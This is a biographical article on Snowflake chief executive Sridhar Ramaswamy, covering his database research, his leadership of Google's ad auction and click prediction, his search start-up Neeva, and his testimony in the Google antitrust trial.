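# Sridhar Ramaswamy: from database research and Google advertising to chief executive of Snowflake

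## Education and database research, to 2003

Sridhar Ramaswamy is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Snowflake, whose software gathers an organisation's data in one place for analysis. According to Snowflake's short biography, *Sridhar Ramaswamy*, he spent more than 15 years at Google, rising from software engineer to head of advertising and commerce, and then co-founded the search engine Neeva, which Snowflake bought in 2023. Before joining Google, he worked on databases for about a decade, first as a doctoral student and then in corporate laboratories.

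Ramaswamy was born on 26 February 1967 in Tiruchirappalli, in southern India, according to the vita in his thesis, *Indexing for Data Models with Classes and Constraints* (1995). He went to high school in Bangalore, earned a Bachelor of Technology degree in computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, in 1989, and then joined the doctoral programme at Brown University in the United States. Brown awarded him a master's degree in 1991 and a doctorate in 1995. His supervisor, Paris Kanellakis, introduced him to indexing, and Ramaswamy wrote in the acknowledgements that the central ideas of the thesis grew out of their discussions.

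### What a search costs

An index is a data structure that lets a computer find matching records without reading everything stored. The databases Ramaswamy studied kept their records on disk, where data is read in fixed-size pages of roughly a hundred to a thousand items each. Fetching a page takes so much longer than examining it that theorists judge an index mainly by the number of pages a search has to read.

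The standard index is the B+-tree. It stores records in order of one attribute, such as salary, along a chain of pages. Above the chain is a shallow tree of pages that guide searches, each with about as many branches as fit on a page. A search goes down the tree to the start of the wanted range, then reads along the chain to the end of the range. With $n$ records, $B$ records to a page and $t$ results, a search takes $O(\log_B n + t/B)$ page reads in the worst case, where the $O$ omits a constant factor.

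In a table of a million records, stored 100 to a page, a query with 1,000 results takes about 13 page reads, up to constant factors. Descending the B+-tree takes $\log_{100} 1{,}000{,}000 = 3$ reads, and reading the results takes $1{,}000/100 = 10$. Reading the whole table would take 10,000. Any method needs at least 10 reads for the results, since they fill ten pages. The B+-tree reaches that minimum because it stores neighbouring salaries next to each other.

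### Searching by attribute and class at once

This arrangement was not enough for object-oriented databases, which sort records into a hierarchy of classes. In the thesis's running example, Professor and Student are subclasses of Person, and Assistant Professor is a subclass of Professor. A search for all professors earning between 50,000 and 60,000 dollars must therefore include assistant professors in that range. Such a query restricts both salary and class, and Ramaswamy compared several ways of handling it with ordinary B+-trees. In the table, $c$ is the number of classes, and constant factors are left out.

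| Method | Storage in pages | Page reads per search |
|---|---|---|
| One index over all records, discarding other classes | $n/B$ | no good guarantee |
| One index per class, without its subclasses | $n/B$ | $c \log_B n + t/B$ |
| One index per class, with its subclasses | up to $c \cdot n/B$ | $\log_B n + t/B$ |
| Class-divisions | $(n/B)\log_2 c$ | $\log_2 c \, \log_B n + t/B$ |

Most systems of the time used a single index, in which a search for assistant professors in a salary band also has to go through everyone else in that band.

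The class-divisions algorithm starts by treating this as a search in two dimensions. Each class gets a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that contains the stretches of its subclasses. Person gets the whole line, Student the part from 1/3 to 2/3, Professor the part from 2/3 to 1, and Assistant Professor the part from 5/6 to 1. Each record then becomes a point with a class coordinate and a salary coordinate, and the query about professors becomes a rectangle.

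Two-dimensional search is hard because no single ordering of the points keeps the contents of every rectangle together on disk. Ramaswamy's standard test was a square grid of points. If a disk page holds $B$ points, several well-known structures divide the grid into blocks of $\sqrt{B}$ by $\sqrt{B}$ points, so a query along a straight line finds only $\sqrt{B}$ useful points on each page. With 100 points to a page, retrieving 1,000 results takes 100 reads instead of the ideal ten.

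Class-divisions gets around this by storing records more than once. It groups the classes into larger and larger blocks and builds an ordinary B+-tree for each block, so that a few of these trees together cover any class and its subclasses. For a chain of four classes, numbered from the bottom, it builds one index for class 1, one for classes 1 and 2 together, one for class 3 and one for all four. A query on class 3, which includes the two classes below it, searches the second and third of these indexes. This takes roughly twice the storage of a single index, and a hierarchy of 128 classes takes at most seven times as much. Ramaswamy shared credit for the algorithm with Kanellakis, Darren Vengroff and Jeffrey Vitter, his co-authors on *Indexing for Data Models with Constraints and Classes* (1994), which also gave a more elaborate method with a better bound on search time.

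He developed a second technique, path caching, with Sairam Subramanian. Many search structures designed for main memory are binary trees with a list of records at each node. With a million records, a path from the top of the tree to the bottom has about 20 nodes. Packing the tree into pages lets a search find the path in about three reads, but the computer must then read as many as 20 separate lists, and a list of four records takes the same single read as a list of a hundred. Path caching copies the short lists on a path into one place at the bottom, so a search can read them together. Lists that fill a page or more stay where they are, since reading them wastes little. Searches then reach the B+-tree's bound, and the extra storage grows only slowly with the page size for the simpler kinds of rectangle.

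Although its storage needs grew slowly in theory, the version of path caching that would have handled class hierarchies needed about 40 times the storage, which Ramaswamy called unrealistic in practice. He also judged the more elaborate method from the 1994 paper too complicated to implement, so he tested the simple algorithm.

The experiment compared class-divisions with the single index on six hierarchies of four to fifteen classes. Ramaswamy chose some hierarchies because they were hard to index and others because they were typical of real situations, and filled them all with artificial records. In the main series, each class held 10,000 small records, each page held 4,096 bytes, and both methods answered the same 200 queries. Class-divisions typically used less than three times as much storage as the single index (2.17 to 3.27 times across the six hierarchies) and needed less than an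 eighth of the page reads. For some classes, the single index needed more than 64 times as many page reads as class-divisions.

Ramaswamy called this "conclusive proof" that using more storage can guarantee query times, which is somewhat stronger than his experiment supports. He counted the read requests of a stand-alone program and did not measure elapsed time inside a working database. More importantly, the gain is largest for classes at the bottom of the hierarchy and close to nothing at the top, where both methods search the same index. The average of eight assumes that users query every class equally often. Updates also take more work, because some records are in three or four indexes. In the method's favour, the evenly spread test data suited the single index, and skewed data would probably have widened the gap.

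In *OODB Indexing by Class-Division*, Ramaswamy and Kanellakis (1995) presented the method as a practical alternative that database makers could build from their existing B+-tree code. *Index set*, a later paper on the same problem, accepts that the method is practical but says that real object database systems had used only the single index. It cites the 1995 paper for this claim, so it is weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

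### Bellcore and Bell Labs

The addresses on Ramaswamy's papers show that over the next few years he worked at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), then at Bell Labs, and then at the software company E.piphany in Palo Alto, California. Short biographies are vague about this period. Computer History Museum's *Sridhar Ramaswamy*, for example, lists research positions at "Bell Labs, Lucent Technologies, and Bell Communications Research" without dates, as if these were three employers, but Lucent was the parent company of Bell Labs at the time. The 1995 paper by Ramaswamy and Kanellakis lists him at both Bellcore and Brown. *Join Synopses for Approximate Query Answering*, a memorandum by Acharya, Gibbons and colleagues (1998) dated 5 November, lists him at Bell Labs in Murray Hill, New Jersey. A footnote in the conference version, Acharya, Gibbons and colleagues (1999), lists him at E.piphany,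 so he moved there between November 1998 and the middle of 1999. He started at Bell Labs sometime between 1995 and 1998.

The join synopses paper dealt with data warehouses, databases that gather an organisation's records in one place for analysis. Calculating an exact total over a large warehouse could take minutes or even hours, and often an analyst needs only the first few digits. Totals can be estimated from a 1% random sample of each table, but this fails when a query has to join tables, for example by matching orders to the customers who placed them. The customer for a sampled order has only a 1% chance of being in the customer sample, so the joined result contains 0.01% of the true one, too little for a good estimate.

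Acharya and colleagues sampled only the table at the centre of the join. They looked up each sampled record's matching rows in the complete versions of the other tables, and stored the result in advance as a synopsis. One synopsis per table is enough to produce a proper random sample of any join that follows the database's built-in references from one table to another. They calculated that 1% samples of every such join in a standard benchmark database would fit in less than 15% of the original space. Lucent held the resulting patent, *Join Synopsis-Based Approximate Query Answering* by Acharya, Gibbons and colleagues (2005).

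### Finding the odd ones out

Ramaswamy's other main project at Bell Labs concerned outliers, the records that look least like the rest. Credit card theft is the standard example, because the thief's purchases are unlikely to resemble the owner's. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, which he published with Rastogi and Shim in 2000, also lists him at E.piphany, again with a note that he did the work at Bell Labs.

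An earlier definition, by Edwin Knorr and Raymond Ng, counted a point as an outlier if too few others lay within a fixed distance of it. The user had to guess that distance, and the method did not rank the outliers. Ramaswamy, Rajeev Rastogi and Kyuseok Shim instead ranked points by the distance to their $k$-th nearest neighbour, for a fixed $k$. The points with the largest distances are the outliers, and the user chooses how many to report rather than guessing a distance.

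They tried it on statistics from the 1997–98 season of the National Basketball Association, leaving out players who had scored fewer than 100 points and rescaling each column so that all counted equally. Using rebounds, assists and points per game, with $k = 10$, they ranked Dennis Rodman first with a distance of 7.26, followed by Rod Strickland with 3.95. Rodman scored below average, but his 15 rebounds a game were nearly 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Most of the top players were similar specialists, and the first all-round player, Karl Malone, came fifth. This somewhat surprised the researchers, but it follows fairly directly from the definition, since one extreme statistic is enough to put a player far from everyone else.

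Calculating the distance for every point is slow, and almost all of that work goes on points that are obviously ordinary. The paper's main algorithm avoids most of it:

1. It groups nearby points into a few thousand partitions and draws a box around each.
2. From the distances between boxes, it works out a lower and an upper limit on the score of any point in each partition.
3. If the user wants 100 outliers, it takes the partitions with the highest lower limits until they hold at least 100 points. The lowest of those limits is a floor, because at least 100 points are already sure to score that much.
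4. It throws out every partition whose upper limit falls below the floor, and calculates exact scores only for the points that remain.

On 101,000 artificial points in two dimensions, comparing all pairs took about five hours, a search with a spatial index took under five minutes, and the partition method took about half a minute. Only 230 points remained as candidates in the partition method's last step. The time for the index search excludes building the index, so the comparison, if anything, understates the partition method's advantage. But the data suited the partition method, since they consisted of 100 round clusters on a grid with 1,000 stray points scattered among them. The pruning also becomes less effective when partitions hold many more points than $k$, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found when they increased the data set to a million points without adding partitions.

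They were also cautious about data with many attributes. The method was still about 30 times faster than the index search in ten dimensions, but as dimensions increase, points spread out more evenly and the distance between two of them becomes a poor guide to how alike they are. In the basketball data, the lists were more interesting with two or three columns than with more. The method was also limited by using one standard of distance for the whole data set. At the same conference, Markus Breunig and colleagues proposed identifying "local" outliers by taking into account how dense a point's own neighbourhood is.

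Ramaswamy's Bell Labs papers seem to be his most lasting research. On rmarcus.info's page *Sridhar Ramaswamy*, which ranks database papers by the citations linking them, the join synopses paper is 138th and the outlier paper is 583rd. The three papers behind his thesis all rank below 2,000th.

### E.piphany

E.piphany sold customer relationship management software, which companies use to track their dealings with customers. It had started with products for marketing departments, according to Stanford eCorner's *What E.piphany Does* (2005). Ramaswamy became a director of engineering there, responsible for the analytics platform, according to the Computer History Museum. Although his job was now to build software for sale, he was still publishing in 2000, when a technical overview of E.piphany's product appeared under his name at a database conference.

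He said of these years, in an October 2026 interview quoted in *Lessons from Sridhar Ramaswamy*, "I was okay doing research, but I was never passionate about doing research". He added that he had not realised this at the time. In 2003 he gave up the director's title and joined Google's search advertising team "as an individual software engineer", as he told Masters of Scale in *How to scale tech responsibly*.

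## Google's advertising business, 2003–2018

Ramaswamy chose Google because he thought the company was rethinking how computing worked, and he wanted to learn it from the ground up. Google happened to put him on the search advertising team, he said in March 2025 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy About Data and AI*. The advertising group was something of a "backwater", according to Business Insider's *This unknown Google exec fought a brutal internal battle*, but it was already making a lot of money. Ramaswamy told Masters of Scale that this rather embarrassed Google, which prided itself on search.

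The team worked on AdWords, which Google now calls Google Ads. Advertisers use it to bid for places beside the results for particular searches. Google launched AdWords in 2000 and adopted the basic design of its auction in 2002, before Ramaswamy joined the company.

### The auction

Advertisers pay only when someone clicks, so a high bid earns Google nothing if nobody clicks on the advertisement. AdWords therefore multiplies each bid by the chance of a click and ranks advertisements by the result, which is the most Google could expect to earn from showing each one once. Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 a click and 1% of the people who see its advertisement click on it, while B bids $1.00 and 3% click. A's score is 2 cents and B's is 3 cents, so B ranks first despite bidding half as much.

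B doesn't pay its full bid. It pays the lowest price that keeps it in first place, which is the price at which its score equals A's: $2.00 × 1% ÷ 3%, or about $0.67. In general, if $b$ is the bid and $q$ the click rate, the advertiser in position $i$ pays

$$p_i = \frac{b_{i+1}\, q_{i+1}}{q_i}$$

for each click. An advertiser whose advertisement attracts more clicks pays less per click for the same position. The real auction also has minimum prices and other measures of quality, such as how useful the advertiser's own page is.

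Google has to predict the click rates, and mistakes are expensive. In the table below, the prediction for A is correct and only the prediction for B varies. The last two columns give figures per thousand showings for first place only.

| Predicted click rate for B | First place | Price per click | Clicks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (correct) | B | $0.67 | 30 | $20 |
| 1.5% (too low) | A | $1.50 | 10 | $15 |
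| 6% (too high) | B | $0.33 | 30 | $10 |
| None: rank by bid, winner pays the next bid | A | $1.00 | 10 | $10 |

In this example, an auction that uses good click-rate predictions earns twice as much as one that ignores click rates, but a prediction twice as high as it should be eliminates that gain.

According to Business Insider, Ramaswamy was in charge of the algorithms that put advertisements in the most profitable order, and he deserves "partial credit for the destruction of Yahoo". Yahoo ranked its search advertisements by bid alone. Google earned more from each search, so it could pay other companies more for sending it traffic. Google already ranked advertisements by click rate when Ramaswamy arrived, so his share of the credit must be for improving its predictions of that rate.

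The auction was not transparent to bidders. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads turns 23* recounts that at a federal antitrust trial in 2023, Google confirmed that the highest bidder doesn't necessarily win and disclosed that it had quietly raised advertising prices by as much as 10%. It is unclear how much of this happened under Ramaswamy.

### Click prediction and the move to phones

One of the team's prediction systems, which Ramaswamy called Smart Ass, was among the largest early systems to use logistic regression. This method gives a weight to each clue about a search and an advertisement, adds the weights into a total $z$, and converts the total into the probability of a click, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A total of −4.6 gives a probability of about 1%, and −3.5 gives about 3%.

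The system learns the weights from both the advertisements people clicked and the ones they saw and ignored. To do this, the team had to join the log of advertisements shown with the log of clicks, for users all over the world and on schedule. Ramaswamy had worked on joins at Bell Labs, but he said that at Google he had to relearn what he knew about software. Conventional databases played only a small part. Advertisers' changes to their campaigns went into MySQL, a widely used database program, and for a while he administered those databases part-time.

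At first, a thousand impressions on phones earned Google only 8% or 10% as much as a thousand on desktop computers. In early 2023, Ramaswamy told the technology podcast No Priors that average revenue in the United States was $40 to $50 per thousand searches. If desktop searches earned that much, the same searches on phones would have brought in about $4 or $5, so Google stood to lose most of its revenue from anyone who switched. He told Stratechery that he was "one of the key players" in the five years of work it took to bring the ratio closer to 100%, and that it was "truly terrifying".

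### Sharing the top job with Susan Wojcicki

Ramaswamy rose through engineering posts on AdWords, shopping and payments. When he became a vice president, he had a meeting with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who did not remember his name. Ramaswamy took offence and told a colleague that his new goal was to make Page remember it. Business Insider took this story from Amir Efrati's profile in The Information, *The Ascension of Google's Sridhar Ramaswamy* (2015).

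In 2013 he became senior vice president for advertising and commerce, a title he shared with Susan Wojcicki. In Sequoia Capital's *Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy on Using Data to Create Simple, Reliable AI*, he said that he ran search advertising for close to a decade and then all of advertising and commerce for five years. The decade probably includes years when he ran only parts of search advertising, since he joined as an individual engineer and would otherwise have become its head within a year or so. The five years include the period when he shared the post.

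By late 2013, Ramaswamy and Wojcicki were "at war", according to The Information. They complained about each other to colleagues and disagreed about whether to use Google search data to improve advertising elsewhere. Searches are good evidence of what people want to buy, but they can also be very private. In one meeting, Ramaswamy suggested that Wojcicki and her team were "hiding the truth", according to a person present. Business Insider reported that during an argument in front of senior staff, he told her to "just say" what she really wanted to do. Someone who was there said the two "could barely be in a room together".

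Accounts differ on what exactly they disagreed about. The Information describes a plan to improve advertising on Google's own sites, such as YouTube. In Business Insider's summary, Ramaswamy fought to stop other executives from mining users' search histories for advertisements on sites that Google did not own. These may be two parts of the same argument, or the summary may be inaccurate. If he did oppose the use of search histories, he objected to one kind of tracking about five years before he left, which would make his later criticism of tracking more believable. But the accounts of these meetings rely on unnamed sources, and Ramaswamy, who had built up search advertising, also had a territorial reason to keep its data to himself.

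### Sole control and the departure of Joerg Heilig

Wojcicki left to run YouTube in February 2014, and Ramaswamy took over the whole advertising business. According to AdExchanger's *Sridhar Ramaswamy Makes His Mark On Google’s Ad Business*, published late that year, this put search, display and YouTube advertising under one person for the first time. (Display advertisements are the ones that appear on web pages rather than beside search results.)

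Wojcicki had largely left display advertising to Neal Mohan, who handled products, and Joerg Heilig, who handled engineering. Ramaswamy was far more involved in the details. He brought in two engineering vice presidents, Scott Silver and Eisar Lipkovitz, who essentially split Heilig's job, and the three men reviewed Google's display products one by one. One source said product leads had to "justify their existence". Over the summer, the review slowed a planned merger of two overlapping systems for publishers, but the merger then picked up speed again.

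Heilig left display advertising in May 2014 and moved to Google's cloud business. AdExchanger's sources said he "didn't get along" with Ramaswamy, and the article suggests that closer supervision may have felt like a demotion. Its account of the friction comes mostly from anonymous sources, some of whom were more favourable. One said Ramaswamy was asking difficult questions because he "just wants to understand the makeup of the team", and several said Ramaswamy and Mohan got on well. AdExchanger also noted that a handful of departures from a group of roughly 2,000 engineers doesn't necessarily mean there was a problem. Ramaswamy has described himself as a "very hands-on technical leader" for most of his time at Google, which is consistent with both the complaints and the defence.

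### How much of the growth was his

Google's revenue was about $1.5 billion in 2003, nearly all of it from advertising. Sources disagree about how large the advertising business was when Ramaswamy left. Detrick (2018) put it at $95 billion in *The 15-Year Google Veteran Who Took Its Ad Business to $95 Billion*. Masters of Scale and 20VC's *Sridhar Ramaswamy, CEO @Snowflake* (2025) both put it at over $100 billion, and Fortune (2024) at $115 billion.

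The figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported advertising revenue of about $95 billion for 2017, the last full year before Ramaswamy left, and about $116 billion for 2018. When he left in October 2018, advertising revenue over the previous twelve months was already above $100 billion. Fortune's number is close to the 2018 total, which includes the months after he left.

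Ramaswamy was an engineer without a team in the early years, so the Masters of Scale biography is wrong to credit him with leading the business all the way from $1.5 billion. AdExchanger put the business at more than $50 billion when he took full control. It therefore grew more than thirtyfold before he was in sole charge and roughly doubled while he was, although about half of the increase in dollars came while he was in sole charge.

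Sourcery's *Inside Snowflake* attributes the growth to better search relevance, auctions, measurement and machine learning, and to better tools for advertisers. Ramaswamy also gives a lot of credit to "incredibly shrewd business deals". Many of these were default agreements, in which a browser or phone maker presets one search engine, usually for a share of the resulting search revenue. He mentioned deals with Apple, Firefox and PC makers, and earlier ones with AOL and Yahoo. On No Priors, he said that in the early years Google gave AOL more than 100% of the revenue from its searches, and Yahoo close to 100%.

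Credit for the growth is hard to divide between engineering and deals, because better ranking helped pay for the deals, and the deals brought in more searches on which to auction ads. Ramaswamy's strongest claim to credit is for the click predictions and the move to phones, though he was one of several leaders there too. His 20VC biography says he had "an integral part" in the growth, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

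### Why he left

In early October 2018, Google announced that Ramaswamy was leaving for Greylock Partners, a venture capital firm, and that Prabhakar Raghavan would replace him. Some later reports wrongly date his departure to 2017.

He gave his fullest reasons in June 2020, when he was introducing Neeva, a search engine without advertisements. According to Search Engine Land's *Former Google ad boss Ramaswamy to launch new search engine Neeva*, he told the New York Times that constant pressure to keep Google growing had seriously harmed its users. He said that advertisements pushed useful results down the page and that online tracking reduced privacy. He called it "a slow drift away from what is the best answer for the user".

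He also told the newspaper about November 2017, when the Times of London and the BBC reported that advertisements for major brands were running on YouTube videos of children that had attracted sexual comments. Mars and Adidas were among the companies that suspended their advertising. YouTube said that no advertisements should be running on such videos, and it turned off comments on many of them. In December, Wojcicki promised that in 2018 more than 10,000 people across Google would work on content that might break its rules. The scandal affected both Wojcicki, who was responsible for YouTube, and her former rival Ramaswamy, who was responsible for the systems that sold its advertising.

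Ramaswamy's complaint about the number of advertisements was partly about his own decisions. He told Crawford (2021), in *The Neeva gamble*, that Google had started with unobtrusive advertisements on the right of the page and then added them above the results, where they took up more and more space. "We made a series of decisions that increased ad load," he told Masters of Scale. In *A new way to search that works just for you* (Ramaswamy, 2020), he blamed the daily pressure to return value to shareholders, and wrote that as head of advertising he had "truly believed" in ad-funded search.

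He described to Masters of Scale how such decisions go wrong in technology companies. A team finds that a feature may be harming users and proposes giving up 2% of revenue to raise a measure of their happiness by 0.25%. An executive asks the team to prove that it can't find a cheaper fix. Nobody can prove that, so the change never launches. The loss of revenue is definite, while the long-term benefit is hard to measure. As a counterexample, he said Google's leaders once gave up at least $100 million a year in revenue by dropping pornographic advertisements from search, although no experiment could have shown that this was worth it.

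His other main objection was to conversion tracking, which tells an advertiser whether a click led to a purchase or another action it wanted. This makes advertising much more effective, but it requires following people after they leave the search page. As a result, he told Crawford, "a host of people" track everything people do online.

He also thought that some bad advertisements were unavoidable. In AdExchanger's *Former Google Ads Leader Ramaswamy On Why His Next Startup Doesn’t Run*, he talked about fraudsters who target older people through search advertisements. He said his team had tried hard to keep quality up, but that an automated system based heavily on bidding will always produce such cases. This is because the auction uses bids and click rates, which don't measure honesty, so a fraudster can score high on both.

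It is unclear how much these objections had to do with his leaving, because his accounts differ. He told Masters of Scale that at some point "my head exploded" and he no longer wanted to be a part of it. But in October 2022 he told The Capitol Forum that he left because he had been at Google for a long time and wanted to do something different. When Stratechery asked in 2025 whether he left partly because Google had changed, he answered "It's none of that" and said he had wanted a "reset button" after more than 15 years on one kind of product. The critical account suited him as a founder selling an alternative to Google, but that can't fully explain the difference, because he was still running Neeva when he gave the milder account in 2022. He probably had both motives and emphasised different ones at different times.

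### His later reassessment

In the No Priors episode *Meet Snowflake Intelligence* (November 2025), Ramaswamy said he was "actually more proud" of the search advertising team's work than he had been when he left Google. The remark probably came during a discussion of how AI changes the advertising model, near the end of the episode.

It was less of a reversal than it sounds. In early 2023, while still running Neeva, he had told the same podcast that Google's search advertising team tried "for a very, very long time" to maintain its quality standards. He compared it favourably with Amazon, whose search he called "a joke" because it had so many advertisements. But he also complained about two screenfuls of advertisements on a phone search, after having spent five years trying to raise revenue from phone search himself, and he called the argument that advertising makes products free for everyone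 "entirely self-serving".

Ramaswamy could be proud of the team and still think the business model was bad for search. He told Stratechery in March 2025 that Google was an amazing company but that "business models also have shelf lives", and that a company making $200 billion from one model finds it very hard to switch to one that might make nothing.

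## Greylock and the search engine Neeva, 2018–2023

Ramaswamy joined Greylock as a venture partner in October 2018. He told Greylock in an interview for its website that his best memories of Google were of small teams building new products. At Greylock, he advised start-ups while he worked out what to do next. Several earlier Greylock partners had started companies from inside the firm, and he did the same in 2019, founding Neeva with Vivek Raghunathan, who had worked on search and YouTube advertising at Google.

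Greylock, Ramaswamy's firm, then invested in Neeva. Ramaswamy also put his own money into the first round. Sequoia Capital was another large investor, according to Localogy's *Neeva is Now a Former ‘Google Killer’*. By June 2020, Neeva had 25 employees and had raised $37.5 million. It raised $77.5 million in all. Greylock, which published some of the fullest interviews about the early product, had a financial interest in making Neeva sound promising.

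### A search engine paid for by its users

Neeva carried no advertisements and planned to make its money from subscriptions. This was partly because of Ramaswamy's criticisms of ad-funded search, but he also made a commercial argument in a 2021 Greylock podcast. A search company can increase its advertising revenue by gaining users, getting people to search more, charging advertisers more or showing more advertisements. He said that smartphone sales were flat, search habits hardly change and advertisers eventually rebel against higher prices. The remaining option is to show more advertisements, which annoys users and creates an opportunity for a rival.

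Ramaswamy compared this to American network television, where advertisements had grown to eight minutes in every half hour before viewers turned to recorders, HBO and Netflix. But HBO and Netflix had programmes that people couldn't watch elsewhere for free, whereas Neeva had to charge for a better version of something everyone already had.

Users could connect their email, contacts and documents to Neeva. A search for a friend's name then showed recent emails and shared documents next to the friend's LinkedIn page. For "noise canceling headphones", Neeva put comparison sites and brands the user trusted at the top, where Google would have shown advertisements.

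Ramaswamy promised that Neeva would use a person's searches and connected accounts only to improve that person's results, and would never make money from the data. To find local results, Neeva used the searcher's internet address with the last of its four numbers removed, which leaves 256 possible addresses. It also blurred the location it got from phones and kept no location history. These terms restricted how Neeva used data more than how much it held. Neeva linked searches to the user's account unless the user switched to an incognito mode, and people who connected their email were trusting a start-up with a lot of personal information.

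The podcast's host, Chris Yeh, said Neeva cost five or six dollars a month after a three-month free trial that required no credit card. Neeva later offered a free version alongside a paid version, Neeva Premium.

### Building an index

Neeva at first bought its web results from Microsoft's Bing. In late 2019 it began work on its own search system. A crawler fetched pages from the web, and Neeva stored the most useful ones in an index that it used to answer searches. Ramaswamy testified that by 2022 this system handled "60-odd percent" of Neeva's searches and that he was confident of reaching 80% or 90%, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023). Bing presumably supplied most of the rest.

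Ranking the results was harder. Google and Bing learn which pages are good from the clicks of enormous numbers of users. A new search engine has no clicks to learn from, and it won't attract users without good results. In a 2019 presentation, Neeva proposed using language processing to address this problem. Its models corrected misspellings, found related searches and condensed pages of 1,500 words or more, which made it easier to judge whether a page was relevant. Neeva also collected judgements from human raters and licensed a small set of anonymous data for what Ramaswamy thought was several million dollars a year.

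Ramaswamy considered Neeva's results better than Bing's in some categories and "very comparable to Google" for technical searches, such as programmers looking up error messages. He was judging his own product, and he chose a category with a lot of good material online. Still, a company of about 50 people had built a working search engine in roughly three years without Google's click data, a fact that Google's lawyers later used.

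### Answers with citations

In January 2023, Neeva launched Neeva AI, which answered questions directly. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT about a month earlier. ChatGPT at that time wrote its answers from what its language model had absorbed in training, without looking anything up, and it often made things up. Neeva used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents first and a language model answers from them:

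1. Neeva searched its index for the pages that best matched the question.
2. Its models analysed what those pages said.
3. A language model wrote a single answer of about 80 words from that material.
4. Neeva cited a source for every sentence.

Because the crawler kept fetching new pages, Neeva AI could also answer questions about breaking news, which a model trained months earlier could not. It produced answers for 50% to 60% of searches. Many of the other searches didn't need one because, as Ramaswamy pointed out, someone buying a shoe wants to find a shop.

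Citations make an answer easier to check, but it can still be wrong because the model misread a page or the page itself was wrong. If the initial search finds poor pages, the answer will also be poor. Neeva's founders therefore emphasised that they had their own index. It recorded which other sites linked to a page and other signs of the page's importance, which Neeva could use to choose what the model read.

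Ramaswamy testified that in roughly its last 18 months, Neeva had learned to use language models "effectively, inexpensively, and accurately". He also said its statistics showed users were very happy with the answers. He gave the court no error rates, response times or costs, so his testimony establishes how the system worked but not how well it performed. The case that Neeva was early is stronger, because in October 2023, nine months after the launch, he said mainstream search engines were still introducing similar features.

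### What Neeva earned and what it needed

Few people paid for Neeva. Its subscription revenue was at one point less than $1 million, though growing, according to a news report on one of Google's court filings, reposted on a forum by TWeaK. At $50 a year, the price Ramaswamy used in court, that is fewer than 20,000 subscribers. The revenue was also little more than 1% of the capital Neeva had raised, and less than Neeva paid each year for licensed data.

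Ramaswamy estimated that Neeva needed $200 million to $300 million a year to be more or less self-sustaining. This would have paid for 100 to 150 engineers and a service covering the United States and western Europe, which he thought had about 800 million people together.

At the trial, Google's lawyer suggested a much easier target, saying that Neeva could have competed successfully with 2.5% of users. Ramaswamy was reluctant to accept such a specific number. He said the company had thought in terms of subscribers "as opposed to users", and worked out that 2.5% of 800 million people would be 20 million subscribers at $50 a year. He then agreed that Neeva could have competed at roughly that scale. When the government's lawyer returned to the point, Ramaswamy said the figure had been worked backwards from a revenue of about $250 million.

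These numbers don't fit together, as the table shows. All revenue is at $50 per subscriber.

| Case | Subscribers | Share of 800 million people | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | under 20,000 | under 0.0025% | under $1 million |
| Ramaswamy's target | 4 to 6 million | 0.5% to 0.75% | $200 to $300 million |
| 2.5% as subscribers | 20 million | 2.5% | $1 billion |

Twenty million subscribers would have brought in four times the $250 million that he said the percentage was based on. The lawyer's version fits the figures better, because revenue would be $250 million if 2.5% of people used Neeva and a quarter of them paid. The percentage came from a 2019 document, written before Neeva had devised its premium model, so it was probably never a precise plan for subscribers. Whichever interpretation is right, Neeva needed at least 200 times as many subscribers as its reported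 revenue implies.

### Why the search engine closed

On 20 May 2023, Ramaswamy and Raghunathan announced that they would close the consumer search engine, and it shut down on 2 June. In the closing post on Neeva's blog, they blamed the difficulty of winning users. They wrote that changing a device's default search engine took unnecessary effort and that many people didn't understand the difference between a search engine and a browser. They also mentioned "the different economic environment" and said there was no longer a path to a sustainable business in consumer search.

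Neeva's founders wrote that persuading people to pay was "actually a less difficult problem" than getting them to try a new search engine at all. This is plausible, but the subscription model may still have hurt the company. People who took the trouble to install Neeva were unusually interested in it, so they would have been more willing to pay than the general public. The prospect of a fee may also have put others off trying it, despite the free months.

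Ramaswamy testified that Neeva had enough money to operate until about the middle of 2023, and that it had used its revenue estimates to decide whether to raise another round. Investors had valued the company at $300 million in the previous round. With annual revenue below $1 million, Neeva would have had difficulty justifying that valuation to new investors in 2023.

### The argument over default agreements

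Four months after the closure, Ramaswamy testified in *United States v. Google*, in which the US Justice Department and a number of states accused Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googler's Search Startup Became Antitrust Cautionary Tale* (2023), prosecutors were building their case around start-ups that had failed to establish themselves, including Neeva.

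The judge, Amit Mehta, asked him why Google paid billions of dollars a year for default agreements. Ramaswamy said that the vast majority of people keep whatever search engine their device comes with, so being the default is extremely valuable. Firefox, which receives such payments, could build a screen that lets users choose a search engine in "a matter of a few days of work", he said, but this would put several hundred million dollars a year at risk. He said the payments "freeze the ecosystem in place", even if nobody involved means any harm.

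He gave two examples from Neeva's experience. A senior executive at a mobile carrier loved the product and promised to make a deal happen, but his superiors and lawyers told him to drop it because the carrier's contracts with Google made it too troublesome. Neeva also asked Apple only to add it to the five search engines that users could select in Safari. Neeva was willing to pay, but the talks gradually ended without a deal.

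The carrier story supports Ramaswamy's argument fairly well, although it is second-hand. The Apple story is weaker evidence. Under cross-examination, Ramaswamy said he knew of nothing in Google's agreement with Apple that would have stopped Apple from adding Neeva. When Mehta asked why the talks had failed, Ramaswamy answered, "I honestly don't know."

According to Search Engine Land's *U.S. vs. Google antitrust trial*, Google's general defence was that people use it because it is better and that switching is easy. An economist testifying about defaults disputed that switching is easy, and counted ten steps to change from Google to Bing on an Android 12 phone. Google's lawyers also used Neeva's achievements against the government by having Ramaswamy confirm that Neeva had built an index good enough to compete in the United States, with its own staff and without Google's data. If a small company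 could do that, and needed only 2.5% of users to survive, it is harder to argue that the default agreements left no room for it.

The government's economic expert, Michael Whinston, estimated that these agreements closed off up to half of US searches to rivals. That left the other half open in principle, far more than 2.5%. But many of those searches came from people who already preferred Google, and Neeva had to persuade those people one at a time.

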